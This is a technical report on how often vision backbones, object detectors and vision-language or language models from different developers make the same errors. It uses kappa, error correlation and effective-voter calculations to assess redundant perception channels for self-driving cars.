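Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. Murphy and Brostow show that a "pedestrian" direction, once active, may affect the output in similar ways in different models. That doesn't establish whether a man in a dark coat activates the direction in both backbones, and models usually miss a pedestrian because the direction didn't activate. Usama and Chang look at particular problems, where models can respond differently even if they share directions. Neither study measures how often two camera channels miss the same person.

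The agreement does not appear to extend to every backbone, which matters to buyers. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, with linear classifiers added on top, did not appear to align with the other models. Their neighbour score was 0.140, below the 0.174 for versions with randomised layers. CLIP and SigLIP 2 lost their alignment once the researchers removed the part that the paired text network could explain. Murphy and Brostow conclude that this kind of agreement seems to require training all the way through to words or labelled classes.

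### Fine-tuning on the same driving labels

A vehicle maker does that kind of training when it fine-tunes both backbones on its own labelled road scenes. Training the whole of each channel shifts both sets of features towards whatever helps predict those labels. The developers' original features stay unchanged only if the vehicle maker freezes the backbones and trains just the heads.

Training both backbones on the same labelled examples could remove shared errors. If both confuse people in bulky costumes with statues because they learned from similar web images, a few thousand labelled examples might correct both. But shared labels can also add errors that neither backbone had before. Suppose the annotators never marked people sitting on the kerb, who make up 0.05% of pedestrians, and both channels learn to ignore them. If each channel still misses 1% of pedestrians overall and the remaining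 misses are independent, the share of pedestrians missed by both rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%. Both channels could also learn the same shortcut, for example that people on the road are usually at a crossing.

The closest evidence comes from networks fine-tuned to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Qian and colleagues examined nine such networks with different architectures. The networks' decision variables had an average correlation of 0.69, and the networks had become less like those without this training. In the bell-curve example, two channels with that correlation would both miss about 0.26% of pedestrians. Fine-tuning can therefore make different networks decide more alike. But adversarial training is unusual because it changes the images as well as the objective, so ordinary fine-tuning on driving labels may have a much smaller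 effect.

CKA does not reliably show how fine-tuning has changed a model. Khandaita and Gerken report a test that varied the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of language models, then compared the models' accuracy on two sets of unusual sentences. CKA's rank correlation with the differences in accuracy was at most 0.23 on one set and 0.12 on the other.

None of these experiments fine-tuned backbones from two developers on one set of driving labels. A vehicle maker can do this with its own data. It would divide its drives into two halves, have a different team of annotators label each half, and train each backbone once on each half. It could then use a third set of drives to compare the number of joint misses between channels trained on the same half and channels trained on different halves. If joint misses are clearly rarer with different halves, the shared labels are removing part of the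 benefit of using a second developer. Repeating the test with frozen backbones would show whether training only the heads is enough to cause this.

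## How often do models from different developers fail on the same image?

An engineer can measure how often two detectors fail together by running both on the same labelled images and counting the images that both get wrong. Suppose detectors A and B are each right on 90% of images, and both are wrong on 5%. Then both are right on 85%, only A is wrong on 5%, and only B is wrong on 5%.

| | B right | B wrong |
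|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 85% | 5% |
| **A wrong** | 5% | 5% |

Detectors A and B each fail on 10% of images, and both fail on 5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 1% (10% × 10%). When A fails, B also fails half the time, instead of a tenth of the time.

### Error consistency and error correlation

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring error consistency, or agreement beyond chance in being right or wrong, with a score called kappa (κ). A and B would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of images. They actually agree on 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90. So

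κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measures error correlation by giving each image a 1 if a model is wrong and a 0 if it is right, then correlating the two models' results. The Pearson correlation between A and B is (0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44. Pearson correlation always equals kappa when the two models are equally accurate.

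If both models fail at rate p and their error correlation is ρ, the joint failure rate is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). Gottschalk and colleagues use a close approximation of this formula to show how little correlation a redundant system can tolerate. At a failure rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.44 makes joint failures five times as common as they would be if errors were independent. At a failure rate of 1%, the same correlation makes them about 45 times as common. The product rule, which gives a joint failure rate of p², is roughly right only if the correlation is much smaller than the failure rate.

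Kappa can also look reassuringly low when one model is much weaker than the other. If model A misses 1% of pedestrians and model B misses 10%, including everyone A misses, kappa is only 0.17, even though B never corrects A. Anyone who reports kappa in a safety case should also report the joint failure rate and how often each model catches what the other misses.

### Early results from ImageNet networks

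Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, and 10 people on sorting altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car or dog. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three sets, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than the people's were.

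The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings, although the two networks differ in depth and in how their layers connect. On the shape-and-texture pictures, kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain's visual system, 0.331 between two people on average, and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

These networks were far less accurate on the line drawings than a working perception channel would be on its inputs. DenseNet-121 got 24% of the drawings right and ResNet-18 got 20%, and their high kappa means that they succeeded on mostly the same few drawings. All sixteen networks had also learned from the same images and labels, so the experiment shows that changing the architecture alone does not make errors independent, but it doesn't test a change of developer.

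Gottschalk and colleagues also separated the training data, training pairs of small networks on either the same half of a dataset or different halves. When the two networks had different data, architectures and methods of setting the starting weights, their error correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.58 on handwritten letters and from 0.73 to 0.65 on small colour photographs. Both halves came from one dataset, and two developers' datasets may differ more.

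### Seventeen vision-language models

The largest comparison of recent models is *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, March 2026), which tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images: 20,001 general questions (VQAv2), 5,000 about text in pictures (TextVQA), and 12,578 that require several steps of reasoning (GQA). For each of the 136 pairs of models, Bugaud correlated the two models' scores on individual questions.

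| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within a family | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Average correlation between families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of voters among 17 | 2.86 | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Questions on which the vote overrules the best model's correct answer | 2.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Models from different families share only modestly fewer errors than models from the same family. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions, about the average for this group on VQAv2, would both be wrong on 14.7% of questions if they came from the same family (error correlation 0.67) and on 12.5% if they came from different families (0.53). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. Switching to another family would therefore reduce shared errors by only about a fifth as much as independence would.

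The effective number of voters is a participation ratio computed from the correlations between the models' errors. It would be 17 if the errors were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. On VQAv2, a single pattern, in which most models tend to get the same questions right or wrong, accounts for 58% of the variation.

The last row of the table covers what Bugaud calls misleading questions, where the best model is right but an accuracy-weighted vote picks a wrong answer. Five of the 17 models belong to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and can dominate the vote, so Bugaud gave each family a single vote. This raised the score on misleading VQAv2 questions from 0% (by definition) to 26.0%, compared with 78.9% for the best model alone. Most of the wrong answers still won, so many of these errors were probably shared between families. Giving each family one vote also lost some questions that the accuracy-weighted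 vote had got right, and overall accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.57%.

### Families, developers and encoders

Bugaud groups models by family rather than by developer. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL count as two families although Alibaba made both, so 10 of the 121 pairs between families compare models from the same developer. The average within families also mostly reflects Alibaba's models, since 10 of those 15 pairs compare versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Three of these versions are the same 7-billion-parameter model with different fine-tuning. The figures of 0.67 and 0.53 are therefore only a rough guide to how much diversity a second developer would add.

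Bugaud lists the models' families and sizes but not their vision encoders. Qwen3-VL uses one of Google's SigLIP encoders, as does Idefics2, the predecessor of the Idefics3 model in this group. Some pairs from different developers may therefore have related encoders, and the correlation between models with unrelated encoders could be lower than 0.53.

Models with separate encoders can still share errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures how much models' answers depend on the picture, partly by blurring regions of it. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which have separate encoders, were most often both wrong on samples where neither model's answer depended much on the picture. Both may have guessed from the wording of the question. If so, the shared weakness is in their language models, and a camera channel without a language model wouldn't have it.

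### A second call or a second developer?

Some of the clearest evidence on whether models from different developers share errors comes from tasks in which a model has to click on the right point. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compares calling the same model twice with calling a different model the second time, always the cheapest of the others. The table shows how often the second call chose the same wrong point as the first, within a small tolerance.

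| First model | Same model again | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 (OpenAI) | 83% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 64% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 (Google) | 73% | 48% |

A different model clearly helps, but it still repeats three to five of every ten errors the first model makes. The sample is small. GPT-6.1 made only 23 errors in this comparison, and the other model repeated nine of them.

Two models can also fail together by clicking on different wrong points, so the joint failure rate for clicks is higher than these percentages suggest. A system that compares the models' answers would detect these failures because the answers disagree, but it would not detect a failure in which two channels both miss a pedestrian.

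The first column is below 100% because these models' outputs are partly random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 to 0.96 between repeated runs of the same model on a path-following test, so a kappa of 0.6 between two such models may be close to the maximum possible. A detector with fixed weights would normally have a kappa of 1 with an exact copy of itself.

### Object detectors in a driving simulator

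Object detection is harder to score than question answering because one image can contain many objects and a detector can report objects that aren't there. Nagao therefore lists, for each image, all the real objects and everything that any detector wrongly reported. Coverage is the average share of this list that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the average share that all detectors get right. Suppose an image shows a person, a bike and a dog. If both detectors find the person, only one finds the bike and neither finds the dog, coverage for that image is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

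Nagao ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and scored all 21 pairs and 35 triples. The last column in the next table is calculated from the other two. One minus coverage is the share of items that both detectors get wrong, and one minus certainty is the share that at least one gets wrong.

| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Share of a detector's errors that its partner also makes |
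|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 36% |
| RT-DETR and FCOS | 0.917 | 0.712 | 45% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.913 | 0.749 | 51% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 69% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 77% |

Independent detectors with these error rates would share about 20% of their errors, and every pair shared more. The three YOLO detectors, all from the company Ultralytics, shared 74 to 77% of their errors with each other. The other 18 pairs shared between 36 and 72%. Nagao concludes that different architectures give better coverage, but pairing SSD with a YOLO detector covered errors no better than pairing two YOLO detectors, even though SSD has a different design. SSD was also the weakest of the five detectors that Nagao tested individually.

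Coverage for triples ranged from 0.863 to 0.947. The best triple was RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD. The three YOLO detectors together reached 0.869, less than FCOS and SSD reached as a pair.

High coverage is only useful if the system can identify which detector is right. When Nagao kept every object that either FCOS or SSD reported, the pair scored 0.551 on mean average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed and false detections, compared with 0.570 for FCOS alone. A car that brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian would detect more pedestrians, but it would also brake for both detectors' false alarms.

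Nagao also compared adding a second detector with adding a second camera. YOLOv8n alone had a coverage of 0.806. Adding a camera 30 centimetres to one side raised this to 0.845, while running RT-DETR on the original image raised it to 0.904. Matching that with the same detector took five cameras. This supports using a different network, at least in one simulated town and with fairly small detectors. Several of these detectors use older backbones such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, so the results may not carry over to large pretrained backbones.

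### The missing test on current backbones

No published study appears to measure how often detectors built on DINOv3, SigLIP 2 or similar backbones miss the same road users. *WALDO* (2026) has the closest design. It ranks six frozen backbones, including DINOv3, SigLIP 2, C-RADIOv4 and a version of Perception Encoder, by how well they find a particular object in a cluttered scene. All six use the same detection head, training data and random seed. If the researchers kept each backbone's result for every scene, they could compute kappa for all 15 pairs without training anything new.

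A vehicle maker could run the same test on its own driving data. Detectors can perform well even when their backbones are frozen. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector with 100 million parameters on a frozen DINOv3 and reported the best results at the time on the COCO detection benchmark.

The closest evidence from real roads compares a camera with lidar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on each sensor's data and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

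| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.28 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.33 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.48 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.39 |

Although these two detectors rely on different physics, their overall kappa is close to the 0.44 of the pair at the start of this section. Part of this agreement comes from distance, since both detectors miss far objects more often than near ones. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this effect when some inputs are harder than others. Within 10 metres, kappa is only 0.16, but joint misses are still 1.8 times as common as they would be if the detectors failed independently.

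The miss rates are much too high for use in a car, partly because Cao and colleagues count an object as missed if the detector finds it but puts it in the wrong place. Two camera channels would probably have a higher kappa than this pair, because they also share their sensor's limits.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

Two detectors can also appear to fail together because the label is wrong. If both correctly report a pedestrian whom the annotator missed, both answers count as errors. Suppose that each detector errs independently on 1% of images and that a random 1% of images are mislabeled. The measured joint failure rate is then about 1% instead of 0.01%, and kappa is 0.49 instead of 0. A test set can therefore show whether two good detectors fail independently only if wrong labels are much rarer than true joint failures.

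Wrong labels and strict scoring could have inflated some of the results above. All 17 of Bugaud's models were wrong on 1.1% of the VQAv2 questions, which would happen less than once in a billion questions if their errors were independent. Some of these questions may have a bad reference answer. GQA accepts only an exact match, so several models could be marked wrong for answering "sofa" if the reference answer is "couch". The correlations were also highest on GQA, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Similarly, two models that click on the same "wrong" point may both have found the right target if the label was misplaced.

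In a simulator, software creates the labels, so no annotator can overlook a pedestrian. But the software may also label objects that the camera can barely see, and Nagao notes that a small number of objects were consistently undetectable.

Bad labels and unclear pictures can't explain all shared errors, because people don't make the same mistakes as networks. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared thirteen image classifiers with human annotators on small photographs. Leaving one classifier out, they ranked the photographs by the share of the others that got them right. As this share rose from none to all, the left-out classifier's accuracy rose by about 100 percentage points but people's rose by only about 8, so the photographs that fooled most classifiers were only slightly harder for people. Even classifiers that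 had learned from different annotators' labels or used different backbones resembled each other more than they resembled people.

Ambiguity does contribute, however. Liu and colleagues also found that classifiers did worse on photographs that people disagreed about or took longer to label.

An engineer should correct wrong labels but keep the ambiguous images. If neither channel detects a person standing at a dark kerb, the joint failure is real, even if an annotator would struggle to see them too. Joint failures should be few enough for people to check every one by hand, ideally without seeing the detectors' output. They should also check a random sample of the other images, because wrong labels can hide joint failures. If annotators never marked people sitting on the kerb and both channels learned to ignore them, both will score as correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators.

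## Which differences between backbones reduce shared errors?

A buyer who replaces Meta's DINOv3 with Google's SigLIP 2 changes the training images, the objective and the network size, but keeps nearly the same architecture. If the two backbones share few errors, the buyer can't tell which difference is responsible. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing networks that differ in only one respect, although most such experiments use older networks and ImageNet photographs.

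### From a new random start to new data

The best evidence that training can make networks fail on different images comes from *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), a Google study of 82 networks. It uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels as the baseline and groups the others by how far their training departs from it: a new random start, new settings such as the learning rate, a new architecture, a new objective or a new dataset. The main comparison includes only networks that are 74 to 78% accurate, so differences in accuracy can explain little of the result.

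For each pair of networks, they counted the images that only one gets right. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. ALIGN is an image-text model from Google, similar to CLIP. "Zero-shot" means that the network classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet labels.

| Partner of the ResNet-50 | What differs | Only one right | Both wrong | Kappa |
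|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Objective (self-supervised) | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 |
| Small CLIP, classifier trained on ImageNet | Objective and data | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 |
| Large CLIP, zero-shot | Objective, data and classifier | 21.4% | 12.8% | 0.40 |
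| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective, data and classifier | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 |

If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 6% of images. Replacing the second ResNet-50 with ALIGN therefore achieves about half of the reduction that independence would bring. (One figure in the paper's appendix gives lower counts of joint errors, which don't match the accuracies used here.)

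The researchers also averaged the two networks' outputs in each pair. The ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and ALIGN (75.5%) together reached 83.4%, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50s. Always choosing the correct network when only one was correct would have given 87.5%.

Even a much weaker backbone can reduce shared errors if its training is different enough. The small CLIP model was only 63.3% accurate without a trained classifier, but it and the ResNet-50 were both wrong on 16.8% of images, a smaller share than for two ResNet-50s. Littlewood and colleagues' warning about unreliable partners still applies, because the same CLIP model did better with a trained classifier.

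CLIP also did better on man-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Networks that differed only in architecture showed no such split between groups of classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's separately collected training data caused the split. In support of this, they found a similar split between CLIP and SimCLR, which both learn by matching related inputs but use different data. However, giving each network more weight on its better classes raised the pair's accuracy only from 80.42% to 80.45%.

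### Is it the data, the objective or the classifier?

The paper's ordering of differences, from random initialization to dataset, is less certain than it looks. Only two networks, SimCLR and a small transformer trained by distillation, represent a change of objective. The share of images that only one network in a pair gets right is 12.8% and 12.5% for these two, which is within the range for the 17 networks with a different architecture (10.3 to 14.7%).

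Networks in the dataset group often differ in objective too. One exception is a small vision transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from the same source as ImageNet. On 12.5% of images, either this transformer or the ResNet-50 was right and the other was wrong. That share was higher when the ResNet-50 was compared with the transformer trained on ImageNet alone. More data of the same kind, with the same objective, did not obviously make errors more diverse.

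The labels used to train the classifier also matter. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested ALIGN and the large CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. In their results, the kappa with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.47 for ALIGN and from 0.40 to 0.48 for CLIP. Joint errors still fell to about 11% for both, because the two models became much more accurate. Some of the diversity in the table's last two rows therefore comes from the models not having trained on the ResNet-50's labels. Two camera channels whose heads are trained on the same driving labels would not have that difference.

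Wrong labels in ImageNet are another complication. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ImageNet's labels with a complete human relabelling and found that 11.1% were wrong. Among the images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label. At that rate, wrong labels could account for up to half of the images that the ResNet-50 and ALIGN both miss. They could also make the two models look more different than they are, since a network trained on ImageNet may learn the annotators' habitual mistakes and be marked correct on images where ALIGN is marked wrong for giving the true answer.

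Guo also looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels got wrong. Of the images the annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no network recognised.

### The same photographs with a different objective

Changing the training objective can do little to reduce shared errors among networks trained on the same photographs. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 trained on labels, all using ImageNet. A linear classifier turned the self-supervised networks' features into class names. On silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency was as high between the two groups as within them. Most networks in both groups also relied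 more on texture than on shape.

SimCLR was a partial exception because it coped better with some kinds of noise. But *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images had the same random crops, blurring and colour changes. The apparent benefit of SimCLR's training objective came from these changes to the images.

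The classifiers may explain some of the agreement. Qian and colleagues suggest that high kappas between networks reflect biases in the classifiers rather than in the features. In the 2020 experiment, for example, a label-trained ResNet-50 labeled more and more images "knife" as the researchers added noise, while three self-supervised networks defaulted to "clock". Networks with such biases are all wrong on most noisy images, whatever their features contain.

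A more recent experiment found a larger effect from adding text. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for the same number of passes, then trained linear classifiers on each model's features.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
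| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |

CLIP and DINO are almost equally accurate on ImageNet but differ by 20 points at identifying car models. Liu and colleagues also searched for pairs of images that one model represented as similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or the text in them, and DINO by colour and style. When the researchers built the backbones into a vision-language model, replacing CLIP's training objective with the one used in the first SigLIP barely changed the results (41.4% against 40.8%). This suggests that training with captions matters more than exactly how a developer uses them.

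This experiment separates the training objective from the images most cleanly, but CLIP also trained on captions, which contain information that DINO's training data lacked. A caption that names a car's model, for example, is a kind of label. The results also include only accuracy, not which images both models got wrong, and on ImageNet, models with these error rates could share nearly all their errors or none.

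### Data against architecture

The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks, including transformers, CLIP and networks trained on up to 940 million images. On sketches, most made much the same errors regardless of architecture or training objective. Some networks trained on far more data, including CLIP, were exceptions, with errors more like people's.

The researchers suspected that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising an elephant by its skin texture. If so, changing the data should reduce shared errors more than changing the architecture. They tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. One was a ResNet-50 trained instead on Stylized-ImageNet, in which ImageNet's photographs are repainted in the styles of different paintings so that texture no longer reveals the object. The table shows the kappa for each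 pair.

| Partner of the ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized images | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape against texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, which sees only small patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

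On four of the five sets, changing the training data but keeping the architecture led to fewer shared errors than keeping the data and switching to VGG-16 or the transformer. On silhouettes, changing the data made almost no difference. The low kappa on stylized images is partly due to the choice of test, because one network had trained on such images and was probably much more accurate on them, and a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be.

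BagNet-9 shows that architecture can matter as much as data if it severely restricts the information a network can use. Current backbones differ far less in architecture than a BagNet and a ResNet do.

Pairing a convolutional network with a transformer has a smaller but useful effect. *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (Filipiuk and Singh, NVIDIA, 2022) compared networks all trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. Pairs of one convolutional network and one transformer made more diverse errors than pairs of the same type. Combining a convolutional network with a transformer also gave better accuracy than combining it with a larger convolutional network, even though the transformer was less accurate on its own. A third design, the MLP-Mixer, looked the most diverse, but mainly because it made more errors.

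Later comparisons support the same conclusion, although they don't count shared errors directly. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found that convolutional networks and transformers of similar accuracy, trained either on labels or with CLIP's objective, made different types of mistakes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) examined 28 convolutional networks and 79 transformers, all highly accurate and trained on at least 50 million images. As overall accuracy improved, serious errors on living things fell slightly faster for transformers than for convolutional networks, while serious errors on man-made objects fell slightly more slowly. At a given accuracy, the number of serious errors hardly depended on a network's size.

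Tests on current models mostly compare whole families, which differ in all these ways at once. When Bugaud clustered the 17 vision-language models by their errors alone, the clusters largely matched the model families. This confirms that families have characteristic errors but does not identify the cause. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues with current backbones such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

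### Sixty-four networks on 23 datasets

Studies of representations cover more training methods than studies of errors do. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared 64 vision networks: 30 trained on labels, 20 self-supervised and 14 trained on images with text. They computed the linear CKA of all 2,016 pairs of networks on each of 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to satellite images and tissue slides.

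The image-text networks were the most alike, whatever their architecture or training data. On a map that placed similar networks close together, all the image-text networks and most of the self-supervised ones formed clusters of their own. There were no obvious clusters by architecture or size.

They then tested whether pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another, by correlating the 2,016 scores between every two datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, which leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, so the ranking of pairs transfers only partly. It transferred best among self-supervised networks and worst for pairs that combined an image-text network with a label-trained one. The scores themselves also changed. Label-trained networks were very similar on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet. The datasets included cars and traffic signs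 but no driving footage, so these results can't show how similar two backbones would be on road scenes.

On ImageNet, many pairs of networks were both accurate and dissimilar to each other. There were no such pairs on narrower datasets, such as those of flowers. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs allow several successful strategies because the background also gives clues about the object, while there are fewer ways to tell closely related flowers apart.

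Dissimilar representations don't guarantee different errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with six other models and found that representational similarity, measured by CKA, was not well correlated with error consistency.

The paper's title credits the training objective, but the available networks make it hard to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. None of the image-text networks had trained on ImageNet, and all the networks trained on the largest datasets were image-text networks. All nine networks in the ImageNet-21k group had trained on labels. The paper lists nine of the 14 image-text networks as trained on LAION data and three as trained on OpenAI's. The similarity among image-text networks could therefore come from learning with captions, from training on the same images, or from the CLIP filter that selected LAION's images.

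Ciernik and colleagues compared six networks chosen to control for architecture and size. The training objective still mattered most, but the comparison did not control for training data. They also compared four convolutional designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on the scene photographs of Places-365. The ranking of pairs by similarity was more consistent across datasets among the networks trained on scenes. Training data can therefore affect how consistent similarity is across datasets, even when the objective and architecture stay the same.

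*MOSAIC* (2026) compares networks for analysing tissue slides and finds that sharing an objective raised similarity by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.051 for sharing a backbone family. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that larger models agreed more with the others on chest X-rays, but this link was no longer significant after accounting for the number of features each model produces, so size may matter less than it appears to.

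### Two companies or two training methods?

These results suggest that two image-text backbones from different companies may differ less than two backbones that one company trained differently. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder both learn from captions, but Meta's DINOv3 does not. If the pattern among the 64 networks holds for these three, Perception Encoder represents images more like SigLIP 2 than like DINOv3.

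However, SigLIP 2's additional self-supervised losses could make it less like Perception Encoder and more like DINOv3.

*MOSAIC* compared Virchow and Virchow2, two models from the same line with the same architecture and the same kind of objective. On measures sensitive to the geometry of the features, they were less alike than pairs of models with different architectures.

There is less evidence on errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN each shared far fewer errors with the ResNet-50 than a second ResNet-50 did. They did not report how many errors CLIP and ALIGN shared with each other, which a buyer choosing between two companies' image-text backbones would need to know.

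## What does adding a third or tenth developer achieve?

A vehicle maker that finds two developers' backbones miss too many of the same objects could add a backbone from a third developer, or a tenth. The studies that cover the most developers test language models, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions.

Language-model companies, like the makers of vision backbones, train similar architectures on overlapping web data. Tests of their models can therefore show whether errors become more independent as a buyer adds models from more companies, and how quickly the benefit of each addition shrinks. These tests can't show how often several cameras miss the same pedestrian, because the two kinds of model fail for different reasons. For example, a detector may miss an object in the dark, while a language model may misread a question.

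### Company, size and accuracy

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They used a regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to that rate.

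| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if both guess at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added if one company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On HELM, how often two models share errors depends much less on which company made them than on how accurate they are. Two strong models from different companies give the same wrong answer more often than two average models from the same company. On HuggingFace, where the sizes are known, models of similar size also agreed more often on wrong answers.

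Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. For two detectors that both miss a pedestrian, the figure would always be 100%, because both have made the same error.

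Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. Their measure extends kappa by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to each answer. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

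Better models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often, because each makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 20% of questions, with a kappa of 0.3, and two newer ones are each wrong on 5%, with a kappa of 0.6. Joint failures fall from 8.8% to 3.1%. But the second developer's model contributes less in the newer pair, where it is right on only 38% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 56% in the older pair.

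### How many independent voters is a panel worth?

Suppose n models are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r. If v is the variance of one model's right-or-wrong record, the variance of the panel's average is (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). An average over m independent models would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

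Three models with an error correlation (r) of 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent voters, and ten count as about 1.8. The count approaches 1/r as more models are added, so it never exceeds 2 in this case.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the formula to models that check product labels, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) to models that pick the better of two answers. The last column below is calculated from the correlations.

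| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective voters | Most that any number could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

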